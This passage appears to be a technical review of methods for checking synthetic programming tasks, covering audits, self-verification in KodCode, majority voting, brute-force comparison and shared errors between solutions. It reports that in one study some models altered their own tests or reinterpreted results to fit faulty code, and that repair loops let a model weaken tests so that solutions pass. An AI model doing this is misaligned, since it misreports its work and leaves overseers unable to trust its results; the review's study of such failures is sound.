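Jacobs and colleagues called an exercise solvable if its description contained everything needed to pass the tests, and 7.5% of exercises failed this criterion. Those descriptions mostly left out what to return in an edge case or how to format a string. Such omissions rarely make an exercise impossible, so most of the failures reflect ambiguous descriptions or overly strict tests, and the share of exercises with no solution at all was probably much smaller.

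| Audit | Sample | Rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Self-Instruct* | 200 general instructions | 92% | Instruction describes a valid task |
| *Self-Instruct* | The same 200 | 54% | Instruction, input and output are all valid |
| Sarsa and colleagues | 120 exercises, read | 75.0% | Statement describes a sensible problem |
| Sarsa and colleagues | 165 exercises, run | 30.9% | Solution passes its own tests |
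| Xie and colleagues | 64 filtered examples | 81.3% | A participant's program passed the tests |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 200 exercises | 92.5% | Description has everything needed to pass the tests |
| Wu and colleagues | 150 filtered contest tasks | 90.0% | Task is well defined |

Averaging these rates would be meaningless because they measure different things on different sets of tasks. Even rates from the same study can have different denominators. Jacobs and colleagues report that 80.0% of exercises had correct tests, but they checked the tests only for the 185 exercises they had rated solvable. Of all 200 exercises, 148 (74%) were solvable and had correct tests.

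Filtering can change a rate more than the choice of model does. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, experts gave one model's unfiltered exercises an average quality score of 0.29 out of 1, and gave exercises from the same model that had passed all the automatic checks an average of 0.87. The scores also reflect whether an exercise practised the intended programming concepts, so they are not solvability rates.

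Selection can also raise the measured error rate. *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (2025) describes a manual check of 100 school-level mathematics problems that a model had made more complex with a version of Evol-Instruct. Of these, 34 had ambiguous wording, wrong answers or other errors. The researchers wanted hard problems, so they had first removed many that a model could solve. Faulty problems are more likely to survive this filter, so the error rate before it was probably lower.

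Comparisons within a study are safer. In *Self-Instruct* and the studies by Jacobs and Wu and their colleagues, reviewers objected to solutions and tests more often than to statements. For Nguyen and colleagues' unfiltered exercises, the experts' average score for the tests alone was only 0.42. This suggests that these methods produce sound statements with wrong answers or tests more often than they produce impossible statements. Part of the difference may come from the reviewing, though, because one failed run can expose a wrong test, while showing that a requirement is impossible may take a proof.

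### Comparison groups and model judges

Showing whether generated tasks are worse than human-written ones requires checking both. *Ada-Instruct* (2023) used ChatGPT to judge whether its generated tasks, and real tasks from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, were coherent and logically sound. ChatGPT approved 80.5% of the generated tasks and 93.0% of the real ones. The 7% of real tasks that it rejected may have been faulty, or ChatGPT may have been wrong about them. Either way, blaming the generator for the full 19.5% of generated tasks that ChatGPT rejected would overstate the problem.

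Researchers now use stronger models for similar work. *BenchEvolver* (2026) describes a system that makes contest problems harder by first changing the reference solution and then writing a new statement and tests to match. Six experienced competitors reviewed 207 of its problems to identify the algorithms they required, but Claude Opus 4.7 was the judge in the main comparison of validity. It rated 97.7% of the system's problems valid, compared with 79.3% for a version that wrote the statement first.

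This comparison is more direct evidence than the scores of trained models that grounding a task in a working program helps. Both versions used the same model to write problems, and both figures cover only problems that passed the system's own checks. The order of writing may not explain the whole gap, because a version that kept no record of earlier attempts reached only 86.2%, which suggests that learning from past failures also matters.

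## Keeping a task when a generated solution passes its tests

Developers often filter tasks by having a model write both a solution and tests, then keeping the task if the solution passes. This method, called self-verification, can be run on every task in a dataset, while human reviewers can check only a few hundred. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *KodCode*, used it to build a dataset of 447,000 Python tasks. They also reported how often self-verification failed for each kind of task, and tried the filter on problems that people had written and tested.

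### The procedure

Xu and colleagues collected statements from 12 sources and removed near-duplicates. Each remaining statement then went through these steps:

1. GPT-4o writes a solution and a set of tests in a single response.
2. The pipeline runs the tests on the solution.
3. A coverage tool checks that the tests reach every branch of the solution, such as both outcomes of each "if".
4. If the solution fails, GPT-4o writes a new solution and new tests from scratch, for up to ten attempts in all.
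5. If no attempt succeeds, the pipeline discards the task.

GPT-4o has to rewrite the tests as well as the solution because a single wrong test would reject every correct solution. But the model could then make the tests easier to pass. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues accepted new tests only if their branch coverage was at least as high as in earlier attempts.

The extra attempts were meant to keep hard tasks in the dataset. Allowing five attempts instead of one raised the average pass rate by more than 20%, and another five added 4%. The researchers discarded tasks for which no solution passed, because these "likely contain inherent flaws".

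About 279,000 tasks passed. A model then rewrote many of their statements as functions to complete, with a signature and examples, which added 168,000 tasks that reused the original solutions and tests. The model had access to the solution and tests while rewriting, but GPT-4o had solved the original statements, not the rewritten ones, which make up more than a third of the dataset. The new wording may therefore have introduced mismatches that self-verification could not have caught.

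### Failure rates by source

The share of tasks that failed all ten attempts varied widely between sources.

| What the statement was based on | Failed all ten attempts |
|---|---|
| A short opening such as "Write a Python function that" | 4.4% |
| Questions made up by seven open-weight models, filtered for quality | 11.8% |
| Code for data structures | 16.8% |
| Package Instruct, a synthetic dataset | 20.7% |
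| Evol-Instruct, a synthetic dataset | 21.1% |
| LeetCode problems | 25.5% |
| Code for algorithms | 27.9% |
| Problems from APPS, a human-written collection | 38.3% |
| Documentation of Python libraries | 45.0% |
| Problems from TACO, a human-written collection | 51.2% |
| Codeforces problems | 51.4% |
| Problems from Code Contests, a human-written collection | 56.6% |

The source with the lowest failure rate was also the least grounded. A model with 7 billion parameters wrote its tasks by completing requests from their first few words, without any code, documentation or example problem to work from. The source with the second-lowest rate was also ungrounded. Tasks based on library documentation failed ten times as often as the sentence completions, even though GPT-4o could decline to write a question if the documentation was inadequate.

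The table can't show whether documentation makes tasks unsolvable, because difficulty and grounding vary together across these sources. The sentence completions are mostly simple functions, while the prompt for documentation tasks asked for a challenging question about a library such as PyTorch or pandas. A solver can fail such a question because it recalls the library's behavior incorrectly.

The five sources based on existing coding problems offer a better comparison because they share the same form of grounding. For each, GPT-4o saw three existing problems and wrote a fourth in the same style. Failure rates still ranged from 25.5% for LeetCode to 56.6% for Code Contests. The difficulty and style of the example problems probably explain most of that gap, although harder examples may also have led GPT-4o to write more faulty problem statements.

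LeetCode-style and Code Contests-style tasks also failed differently. Of the LeetCode-style tasks, 30.8% passed at least once but on fewer than a third of the attempts, compared with only 7.6% of the Code Contests-style tasks. More than half of the Code Contests-style tasks never passed, so a few more attempts probably wouldn't fix most of those failures. Something about the task blocked GPT-4o every time, which could be a broken statement, an algorithm it couldn't work out or a format it couldn't test properly.

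### Results on human-written problems

Xu and colleagues tested the filter on problems from the MBPP and LiveCodeBench benchmarks by running the solutions it accepted against the benchmarks' own tests.

| Benchmark | Problems | Passed self-verification | Of those, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, short Python problems | 90 | 80 (88.9%) | 78 (97.5%) |
| LiveCodeBench, contest problems | 381 | 190 (49.9%) | 189 (99.5%) |

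Errors among the accepted solutions were rare, but the counts are so small that the true error rates could be higher. The 95% Wilson intervals reach 8.7% for MBPP and 2.9% for LiveCodeBench. The MBPP figure also depends on a manual review, in which the researchers excused solutions that followed the right logic but failed because of input formats or rounding.

For LiveCodeBench, "correct" means only that a solution passed the benchmark's tests, and those tests miss some errors. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, a 2025 paper on test quality, reports that LeetCode's own judge found errors in model-written solutions that had passed these tests, in 20% of those for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. The figure of 189 is therefore best read as an upper limit, although the solutions that passed GPT-4o's tests probably came mostly from easier problems, so their error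 rate may be lower.

The filter also rejected 191 of the 381 LiveCodeBench problems (50.1%). These came from programming contests and had working solutions, so nearly all of the rejections were false. Among the synthetic tasks modelled on TACO, Codeforces and Code Contests, 51% to 57% failed. Xu and colleagues don't specify how many attempts they allowed in the benchmark check, and the difficulty of the two sets may differ. Still, the filter can reject about half of a set in which almost every problem is solvable.

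Wrong tests explain many of the false rejections, at least on easy problems. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had the same version of GPT-4o write ten tests for each problem in HumanEval and MBPP. On HumanEval, 89.8% of the expected outputs were correct, but only 59.2% of the problems had a test suite whose expected outputs were all correct. The figures for MBPP were 85.6% and 58.7%. About 92% of GPT-4o's programs passed each benchmark's original tests, so its programs were more reliable than its test suites. On these easy problems, a program that failed the model's own tests was more likely to be correct than wrong.

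Writing new tests helps less than these averages suggest. If wrong outputs were spread evenly and independently, only 34% of ten-test HumanEval suites would be fully correct (0.898^10), but 59% are. The errors must therefore cluster in certain problems, and a second suite for one of those problems is likely to contain errors too.

A filter that rejects so many valid contest problems will tend to leave an easy dataset. Consistent with this, Agentica and Together AI tried several datasets for reinforcement learning and found KodCode too easy for their model. But the simple questions in several of KodCode's sources would also have made it easier.

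### How many unsolvable tasks get through

The benchmark check has one important gap. It contained almost no unsolvable problems, so it can't show how often self-verification accepts them. Let a_u be the share of unsolvable tasks that pass and a_s the share of solvable tasks that pass. Then

odds that a kept task is unsolvable = odds before filtering × a_u / a_s.

The check provides an estimate of a_s, the share of solvable tasks that pass, of about 0.89 for short problems and 0.50 for contest problems. It provides no estimate of a_u, the share of unsolvable tasks that pass. If 10% of the generated tasks were unsolvable and a tenth of those passed, 1.2% of the short problems and 2.2% of the contest problems left after filtering would be unsolvable. The share is higher for contest problems because the filter removes more of the solvable ones.

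Repeated attempts can make this worse. If an unsolvable task has a 5% chance of passing on each independent attempt, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten. A hard but sound task with a 20% chance per attempt has an 89% chance. Ten attempts keep many more sound tasks, but they multiply the unsolvable task's chance of passing by about eight and the sound task's by only about four and a half.

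Nobody has measured a_u for KodCode. Wu and colleagues found that 10% of the tasks in their audit were ill defined after several automatic checks, which suggests that faulty statements survive this kind of filtering. They warn against treating their own checks as "ground-truth certification".

### What a pass proves

A pass proves that one program runs and produces the expected outputs on one set of tests. This rules out some faults, since a solution that calls a nonexistent library function crashes, and no ordinary program can pass two tests that require different outputs for the same input. But the problem statement is not executed. It affects the result only through how the model interprets it, so a task with any of the constructed faults described earlier could still pass.

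| Impossible statement | How a solution could still pass |
|---|---|
| Replace each letter of a text with a single digit, so that the text can always be recovered | The tests use texts with at most ten different letters |
| Find the smallest of n unsorted numbers in time proportional to log n | The tests check the answer but not the running time |
| Print the cost of an order using prices.csv, with no such file supplied | The tests create their own prices.csv |
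| Rank words with sort_by_entropy from Python's statistics module | The solution defines its own function with that name |
| Count the vowels in a word, with a sample output of 4 for "banana" | The tests leave out "banana" |

Two of the example tasks that Xu and colleagues published have problems of this kind. In one, the program must find the longest palindromic subsequence of a string, the longest series of letters, in their original order but not necessarily adjacent, that reads the same in both directions. According to the statement, the output for "abcd" is an empty string because no such subsequence exists. But a single letter reads the same in both directions, so by the usual definition "a" is a valid answer and the empty string is wrong. A program can match the sample only by adding an exception that isn't in the statement.

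In the other task, the program must print the largest number of saplings that can be planted in a grid of up to 1,000 by 1,000 cells. Some cells already contain flowers, and no two saplings may touch, even diagonally. The 3-by-4 sample is correct, but the general problem is equivalent to fitting as many 2-by-2 squares as possible into an irregular region, because if each sapling is the top-left corner of a square, two saplings touch exactly when their squares overlap. That packing problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. The statement sets no time limit, so an exhaustive search would be correct in principle, but it could never finish on the larger grids. A simple greedy program could pass a few small tests without solving the task.

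Full branch coverage doesn't close this gap because it measures only the code that the model wrote. If the solution overlooks a case, it may have no branch for that case, and the tests can reach 100% coverage without testing it. One of the two wrong MBPP solutions failed in this way. The task is to check whether two lines are parallel, and GPT-4o assumed that three coefficients describe each line, but one of the benchmark's tests supplies only two. GPT-4o's tests could cover its whole program without including such a line.

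### One misreading in both the solution and the tests

The other wrong MBPP solution came from misreading the task, which is to find the "minimum sum of factors" of a number. GPT-4o's program returned the smallest sum of any factor pair, but the benchmark's answer is the sum of all the prime factors. For 105, the program's answer is 7 + 15 = 22, while the benchmark's is 3 + 5 + 7 = 15. The program passed GPT-4o's own tests, which may have contained the same wrong answers or used only numbers for which both readings give the same result, such as 12, where 3 + 4 and 2 + 2 + 3 both equal 7.

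The statement arguably permits either reading, so self-verification accepted an ambiguous task. KodCode's procedure makes this agreement between solution and tests likely because the same model writes the solution and then the tests in a single response. The interpretation used in the solution can carry over into the tests' expected outputs.

Newer models still make the same mistake in both their code and the tests they write for it. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave six models 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures bend and vibrate. The models could run and revise their code before submitting it. Of 926 completed submissions, 249 (27%) failed independent tests. According to language models used as judges, the code and the model's own reference calculations shared an error or unchecked assumption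 in 28.5% of these failures. In one case, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter in both, so its code passed its own tests but failed four of the five independent checks.

In 12.0% of the failures, which may overlap with the first group, the model had changed a test, or its interpretation of the result, to fit the code. The most common weakness, found in 73.1%, was that the tests covered too few situations. These percentages describe wrong submissions only. The tasks were sound and came with detailed specifications, so models would probably misread vague synthetic statements more often.

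Having a different model write the tests might help. Hamdi and colleagues tried this with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with each model taking a turn as the coder while the other was the tester. The tester could run the program but not see its source code, and only the tester could approve a submission. Only 16 of 170 submissions (9.4%) were wrong. However, neither model was among the six in the main experiment, and the researchers didn't have either model test its own code. The improvement may therefore be due to stronger models as much as to the separation of roles.

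Tests can also be too strict without the model noticing. *VerifierBench* (2026) examines programs that models wrote to judge whether a task had been completed. For 16 programs that imposed a condition the task didn't justify, it analyzes why the model's own trial runs had missed the problem. In eight cases, the runs had used only solutions that already met the condition, so more trials of the same sort would not have exposed it. The same thing happens in self-verification when a test requires a detail that the statement never mentions but the model's own solution happens to include.

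Some pipelines require the tests to fail before the solution runs, as well as pass afterwards. *CLI-Universe* (2026), which describes how to generate tasks for agents that work in a computer terminal, uses this check. It removes tests that a program could pass by doing nothing, such as those with empty expected outputs in Wu and colleagues' dataset. When the developers wrote new tests for a sample of tasks from an existing benchmark, the official solutions passed on 91% of them. On the other 9%, the new tests rejected a solution that the benchmark accepts.

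### Solving the task again in another language

*Synthetic Function Demonstrations Improve Generation in Low-Resource Programming Languages* (McKenna, Xu et al., 2025) used a second solution in place of tests. The aim was to train models to write Excel formulas, for which little public training data exists. GPT-4o received a Wikipedia table and the documentation for one of the 100 most-used Excel functions, then wrote a question about the table, along with an explanation and a formula. One question asked for Chile's position in a list of nations, which the MATCH function can find.

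The pipeline first discarded formulas that didn't run. GPT-4o then answered each remaining question again in Python, and the pipeline kept the question if the two programs produced the same value, which happened about half the time. The comparison needed special rules for small differences between the two systems, such as Excel counting rows from 1 and the Python library counting from 0.

This check is more independent than self-verification in that a mistake in Excel syntax is unlikely to recur in Python. It offers less protection against a misread question, because the same model interprets the same wording both times. It also tests each question on only one table, so two different methods can give the same answer by coincidence.

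The rejected half was not necessarily faulty. GPT-4o correctly answered only 58.2% of a separate set of human-written table questions when it had to use Excel, and 79.2% of a subset that OpenAI's stronger o1 model had solved in Excel. Formula errors alone could therefore have caused many of the mismatches. The documentation probably made the generated questions easier than the human-written ones, but some of the Python answers would also have been wrong. So a match rate of about half is compatible with nearly all the questions being sound. McKenna and colleagues found that the filter improved the trained model, and they note that they only removed bad examples and did not try to repair them.

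### Repairing failed tasks

*SciWalker* (2026) describes a pipeline that tries to repair tasks that fail its checks. It generates multi-step scientific programming tasks, each with one solution built from basic numerical functions and another that calls high-level scientific libraries. The pipeline runs the tests and compares the two solutions' outputs. If anything fails, it sends the error messages back to the model, which can change the statement, the tests or the solutions. The pipeline then repeats the checks and discards the task only when it reaches a limit on repairs.

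Of the 21,527 task ideas that reached this stage, 17,166 (80%) passed, some after repairs. A quality review covering difficulty and the strength of the tests then reduced these to 8,178. The 80% isn't comparable with KodCode's pass rates, because the model had already rejected two-thirds of the original 66,889 ideas before generating any tasks, on the grounds that they didn't suggest a coherent scientific problem.

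Repair can save sound tasks that KodCode would have discarded. It is also the only one of these methods that can fix an impossible task, because the statement has to change. But the model may weaken the test to get a solution to pass, as some models did in Hamdi and colleagues' experiment.

One worked example in *SciWalker* fits a curve to measurements of a chemical reaction and needed three repairs. The first changed the method in both solutions and altered one of the four comparison tests. The second put a lower limit on the reaction's decay rate in both solutions, and the third changed how both solved the equations and when they stopped. Most of these changes look like improvements to the numerical method. But each repair changed both solutions in the same way, so their later agreement is weaker evidence that either one is right. The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also wrote the task,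 repaired it and graded its quality, so a misreading at the start could have gone unnoticed at every later stage.

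## Checking tasks by agreement between solutions

In self-verification, a model must predict what a correct program would output, and on hard problems its predictions are often wrong. Many developers of contest datasets therefore have models write only the test inputs. They run several separately generated solutions on each input and take the most common output as the expected one. *rStar-Coder* (2025), which describes a Microsoft dataset of contest problems, tried both approaches on 64 problems with known answers. When GPT-4o wrote inputs and outputs together, 12.7% of the outputs were correct. A vote among solutions by QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, gave the correct output for 96.8% of 3,150 inputs. Part of that gap is probably because QwQ-32B is the better solver.

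Agreement is also evidence about the task. If separately written programs produce the same outputs, the models probably interpreted the statement the same way and found a working method.

### Voting, weighting and confirmation

Wu and colleagues used a vote to produce the tests and reference solutions for their contest tasks. Each task starts with a set of test inputs and about eight candidate solutions.

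1. Run every candidate j on every input i, and call the output y(i, j).
2. For each input, take the most common output as the expected output ŷ(i).
3. Sort the inputs by file size into four equal groups, and give them weights w(i) from 1 for the smallest to 4 for the largest.
4. Split the inputs at random into a selection half and a held-out half.
5. Score each candidate on the selection half by adding up the weights of the inputs on which it matches the vote: S(j) = Σ w(i) over all i with y(i, j) = ŷ(i). The highest score wins.
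6. On the held-out half, find the candidate that matches the vote most often, ignoring the weights. If it is the same candidate, store it as the reference solution. Otherwise discard the task.

The weights favour programs that can handle large inputs, where slow methods fail. For 200,000 tasks, the procedure used 1.6 million candidate solutions and about 24 million program runs.

In a constructed example, the task is to print the largest sum of any non-empty run of consecutive numbers in a list. Programs A and B are both correct, but B is too slow for long lists. C prints 0 whenever all the numbers are negative, and D ignores the last number.

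| Input | Weight | A | B | C | D | Voted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2: −3, −2 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| 3: 2, −1, 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4: −1, 5, −2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5: 100 numbers | 3 | 310 | 310 | 310 | 310 | 310 |
| 6: 100 other numbers | 3 | 295 | 295 | 295 | 287 | 295 |
| 7: 100,000 numbers | 4 | 8,140 | none | 8,140 | 8,140 | 8,140 |
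| 8: 100,000 other numbers | 4 | 7,925 | none | 7,925 | 7,911 | 7,925 |

All eight voted outputs are correct, although two of them got only two of the four votes. Suppose the selection half consists of inputs 2, 3, 6 and 7. A scores 10, C scores 9, B scores 6 and D scores 4, so A is selected. A and C both match the voted output on every held-out input, and A is confirmed if the tie is broken in its favor.

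If the two halves are swapped, A and C tie on the selection half with 10 points each. The held-out half now contains the all-negative list, so A does better than C there. If the procedure picks C on the selection half, the winner changes and the procedure discards a sound task for which it had a correct solution. Wu and colleagues don't specify how to break ties. Their main description is looser than their algorithm because it accepts a winner whose held-out accuracy is only "competitively high". Under that rule, the procedure might accept C with three matches out of four and use it as a faulty reference solution.

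### How often the vote is right

Wu and colleagues measured the error rates by applying the procedure to 500 human-written tasks, each with 20 trusted tests. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the candidate solutions.

| Candidates per task | Outputs labelled correctly | Trusted tests passed by the selected solutions | Selected solutions that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94.39% | 91.79% | 84.2% |
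| 8 | 94.73% | 92.15% | 85.0% |
| 16 | 95.13% | 92.50% | 85.8% |

With eight candidates, the solutions selected by Wu and colleagues failed 7.85% of tests, which the paper gives as the error rate. By the usual standard, a program that fails any valid test is wrong, and the error rate was 15%. The wrong solutions therefore failed about half of their tests on average (7.85/15 = 52%). Most of them must have had the wrong method, the wrong output format or a serious speed problem, rather than a mistake on one rare case.

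Going from four candidates to sixteen reduced the labelling error in the experiment only from 5.6% to 4.9%. For tasks from the contest site CodeChef, accuracy was 92.80% with four, eight and sixteen candidates. Independent errors would have produced a much larger improvement. If each program gave a wrong output 20% of the time, independently of the others, and wrong programs always agreed with each other, a majority of five would be wrong 5.8% of the time and a majority of fifteen 0.4%. Most of the remaining errors were probably shared by many of the candidates, though a few may be faults in the trusted tests.

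Mixing models helps more than adding solutions from the same model. In a separate comparison on 500 tasks from the same collection, four DeepSeek-R1 solutions labelled 89.91% of outputs correctly. Two from DeepSeek-R1 and two from Qwen3 labelled 92.55% correctly, which cut errors by about a quarter. Doubling the mixed pool to eight solutions added only 0.39 points. Four DeepSeek-R1 solutions reached 94.39% in the earlier table, and Wu and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the mixed pool's 92.55% can't be compared with the earlier figures, all of which are higher. The comparison also had no pool of Qwen3 solutions alone, so some of the gain may come from Qwen3 being a stronger model.

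High agreement doesn't guarantee accurate tests either. Solutions can agree on easy inputs without that agreement revealing much. When Wu and colleagues had a model produce inputs for existing contest problems, solutions agreed more often if the model wrote the inputs directly (82.0%) than if it wrote a program to generate them (78.8%). But known correct solutions passed only 77.4% of the tests with directly written inputs, against 87.9% of those with program-generated inputs.

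Like the benchmark check of self-verification, this validation doesn't cover impossible tasks. A vote would still produce expected outputs for them, because some output is always the most common. Sorting twelve numbers with at most 24 comparisons is impossible, but every competent program would print the sorted list, so the vote would be unanimous. A task that refers to a missing price list is more likely to cause disagreement, because programs would invent different prices or crash.

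The procedure also never requires the selected solution to match all the voted outputs. Wu and colleagues report that only 23.66% of the selected solutions for synthetic tasks did. Elsewhere, however, they attribute exactly the same distribution to single attempts by DeepSeek-R1. The second description fits better with their human audit, which found 87.3% of reference solutions correct.

### Comparing a fast program with a slow one

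Zhou and colleagues' system, AutoCode, checks new problems by comparing two programs that solve them in different ways. It takes a Codeforces problem rated below 2200 and has a model add, remove or change conditions. The model writes the new statement, an efficient reference solution and a brute-force solution, which tries every possibility and is slow but hard to get wrong. AutoCode keeps the problem if a checker finds the two programs' outputs consistent on every test. Timeouts by the brute-force program don't count as disagreements.

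Comparing solutions is only useful on inputs that the problem statement allows, so a validator checks each input. To build the validator, a model writes 10 valid inputs and 30 that narrowly break a constraint, then writes three candidate validators. The system keeps the candidate that classifies the most inputs correctly. The model also labels these inputs, so if it misreads a constraint, both the labels and the validators may be wrong.

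A Codeforces problem shows why narrowly invalid inputs matter. It asks for two perpendicular line segments, each at least K long, whose endpoints have whole-number coordinates inside a given rectangle. The statement guarantees that an answer exists. In a 4-by-4 square, K = 5 is valid because the diagonals are about 5.66 long, but K = 6 is not. Both values lie within the stated range for K, so a validator that checked only the ranges would accept K = 6, a test that no program can pass.

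The tests include every possible input up to some small size, along with random, extreme and deliberately slow cases. On the small inputs, brute force can find errors that a vote among similar programs would miss. It can also show that an input has no valid answer, as with the divisor task when the input is 7. On the largest inputs, brute force usually can't finish, so nothing confirms the efficient program's output there, but running that program still shows whether it meets the time limit.

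According to Zhou and colleagues, the check filtered out 27% of problems and raised the share with correct reference solutions from 86% to 94%. If the 27% refers to all generated problems, 73 of every 100 remain, and about 69 of those have correct reference solutions.

| Per 100 generated problems | Correct reference solution | Wrong reference solution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 86 | 14 | 100 |
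| Kept | 68.6 | 4.4 | 73 |
| Removed | 17.4 | 9.6 | 27 |

About 17 of every 27 discarded problems had a correct reference solution. The check removed roughly 69% of the problems with wrong solutions, but also 20% of those with correct ones. This breakdown is an inference, but other figures support the interpretation it rests on. Experts judged 61.6% of the problems good enough for training before filtering, and over 80% after. If nearly all of the good problems were among the 73% that were kept, they would make up about 84% of that set (61.6 out of 73).

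The experts were competitive programmers in the top 0.3%. They judged each problem's solvability, the correctness of its reference solution, its quality from 1 to 5, its novelty and its difficulty. Zhou and colleagues combined these judgements into cumulative levels. Level 1 requires a solvable problem, level 2 also requires a correct reference solution, and level 3 also requires a quality score of at least 3. Only 3.2% of the problems were good enough for the most prestigious international contests.

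The experts counted a solution as correct if its central idea was right, even if the code had minor errors. Some of the 17 discarded solutions may therefore have had real bugs, in which case the check was right to discard them. Their problems were still probably sound. Some of the problems with wrong solutions were probably sound too, because the system sometimes writes solvable problems that its own model can't solve. So most of the problems the check discards are probably solvable.

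### Requiring agreement on every input

*rStar-Coder* sets a stricter condition than a vote on each output. GPT-4o wrote about 1.57 million new problems, each based on a human-written contest problem and its solution. QwQ-32B then wrote 16 solutions per problem, and the pipeline ran them on at least 50 inputs. It kept a problem only if at least 60% of the solutions, or ten of the 16, gave identical outputs on the entire set of inputs. For problems based on Codeforces problems rated above 1600, the threshold was 40%, or seven of the 16, which is less than a majority.

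In the largest-sum example, no two programs agree on all eight inputs, so this rule would discard a task that Wu and colleagues' procedure might keep. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) calls this strict voting brittle because it treats valid solutions that differ on a single edge case as unrelated. It proposes scoring each program by its average agreement with the others across the inputs, so that near matches get partial credit.

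About 380,000 problems (24%) passed the test in *rStar-Coder*. The discarded problems include unsolvable ones and ones that were too hard for QwQ-32B, and nobody has counted how many there were of each. Difficulty doesn't fully explain which problems were discarded, because the pipeline kept 34% of problems based on the USA Computing Olympiad but only 7% of those based on LeetCode, which are generally easier. One possible reason is that LeetCode's function format doesn't suit the pipeline's text inputs.

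The 96.8% accuracy comes from a separate majority vote on each output, which didn't require whole programs to agree, so it doesn't directly describe the problems that passed. Outputs that also meet the stricter requirement may well be more accurate, but the experiment didn't measure that.

A test suite can be weak even when its outputs are correct. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined a problem from this dataset about planting 2n − 2 spaces with four types of flower so that exactly n successive flowers match. The statement allows n from 3 to 30, but the tests stop at 9. A program that explores the arrangements by plain recursion passes every test. The number of branches it explores roughly doubles with each extra space, from about 33,000 at n = 9 to more than 10^17 at n = 30, which is too many to finish in practice.

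Zhu and colleagues suspect that the solutions failed to agree on larger inputs, which the pipeline then dropped. A simpler explanation is that the input generator never tried most of those sizes. According to the algorithm in *rStar-Coder*, it tries sizes from 1 to 9 and then powers of ten. Between 3 and 30 it would therefore try only 3 to 10, so disagreement could explain at most one of the 21 missing values, n = 10. Whatever the cause, these tests would not catch a faulty time limit above n = 9, because none of them uses a larger input.

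### Shared errors

*rStar-Coder* justifies its rule by assuming that correct solutions tend to agree while wrong ones tend to differ. Software engineers made a similar assumption in the 1970s when they proposed N-version programming, which runs several versions of a program and takes a majority vote. It works best if the versions fail independently.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested this with twelve models on 224 contest problems. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests and their failures are unrelated, they should share about

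F₁ × F₂ / T

failures. Two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests should have 1.2 failures in common. The observed overlap was on average 2.0 standard deviations above the expected number on ordinary inputs, and 3.4 above it on edge cases. Some overlap is inevitable because certain inputs are harder for every program, but it weakens a vote all the same. Groups of five programs achieved only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and groups from a single model only 24%. Varying the prompt made almost no difference. Most of the models were small or are now old, but the pattern fits Wu and colleagues' results with mixed and unmixed pools.

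*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) found the same problem with newer models. It repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people had separately written a program for a missile-defence exercise, but used coding agents instead of people. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed an initial screen of 200 tests. When these were run on a million random inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, against 115 expected by chance.

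Many of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but several programs calculated the circle through all three points. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), that circle has a radius of 4.25, but a circle of radius 2 can contain them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three programming languages.

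Voting still reduced failures on average. When Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs, the mean number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. But the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. That is about one input in 2,400, so 100 random tests would have only a 4% chance of including any of them. Programs with this flaw would usually agree on every test, and a pipeline could store any of these programs as the reference solution.

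When an error is more common than the correct behaviour, a vote among more programs is more likely to select the error. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, give the example of a Codeforces problem that GPT-4o solved with a probability of only 0.07 per attempt, while the most common wrong behaviour had a probability of 0.23. Eight attempts would produce about two programs with that error and, more often than not, no correct program. With hundreds of attempts, the error would almost certainly get the most votes.

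Holding out half of the tests, as Wu and colleagues do, can't catch such an error, because the expected outputs in both halves come from the same vote. In the largest-sum example, if B and D made the same mistake as C, the voted output for the all-negative list would be 0, and the procedure would mark A, the only correct program, as wrong.

Voting can also fail when a problem has several valid outputs, because correct programs can split their votes while programs with the same bug agree on a wrong output. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a program must replace the question marks in a text with letters so that the text contains a second text as a subsequence. For "??" and "a", both "aa" and "ab" are valid. Wu and colleagues' vote can fail this way because it compares outputs for exact equality, whereas Zhou and colleagues' checker can accept different valid answers.

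Dai and colleagues try to reduce shared errors by having a model also write programs for related problems, such as listing every valid output or working backwards from an output to the inputs that could have produced it. Their tool then tests whether the programs are consistent with one another. Mistakes in different algorithms are less likely to match exactly, and a successful match raised the probability that a program was correct by 16% over other automatic checks. All the problems derive from the same statement, though, so an error in the statement can carry over into every one.

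### Disagreement as a sign of ambiguity

Solutions may disagree because the problem statement is ambiguous. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) reports that ambiguous requirements increase the differences between models' answers and between repeated answers from the same model. It suggests comparing several candidate programs to detect ambiguity.

*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) measures this by grouping programs that give identical outputs on all valid inputs. If p(c) is the share of programs in group c, the disagreement is the entropy

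H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c).

H is 0 if all the programs behave alike and 1 if eight programs split evenly into two groups. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, classifies a requirement as ambiguous whenever H is above 0, meaning there is more than one group.

That rule is too sensitive for hard tasks. The question-mark problem is clearly stated, but GPT-4o's programs for it fall into several groups because most of them are wrong. With a model that often makes mistakes, the rule would label nearly every contest problem ambiguous.

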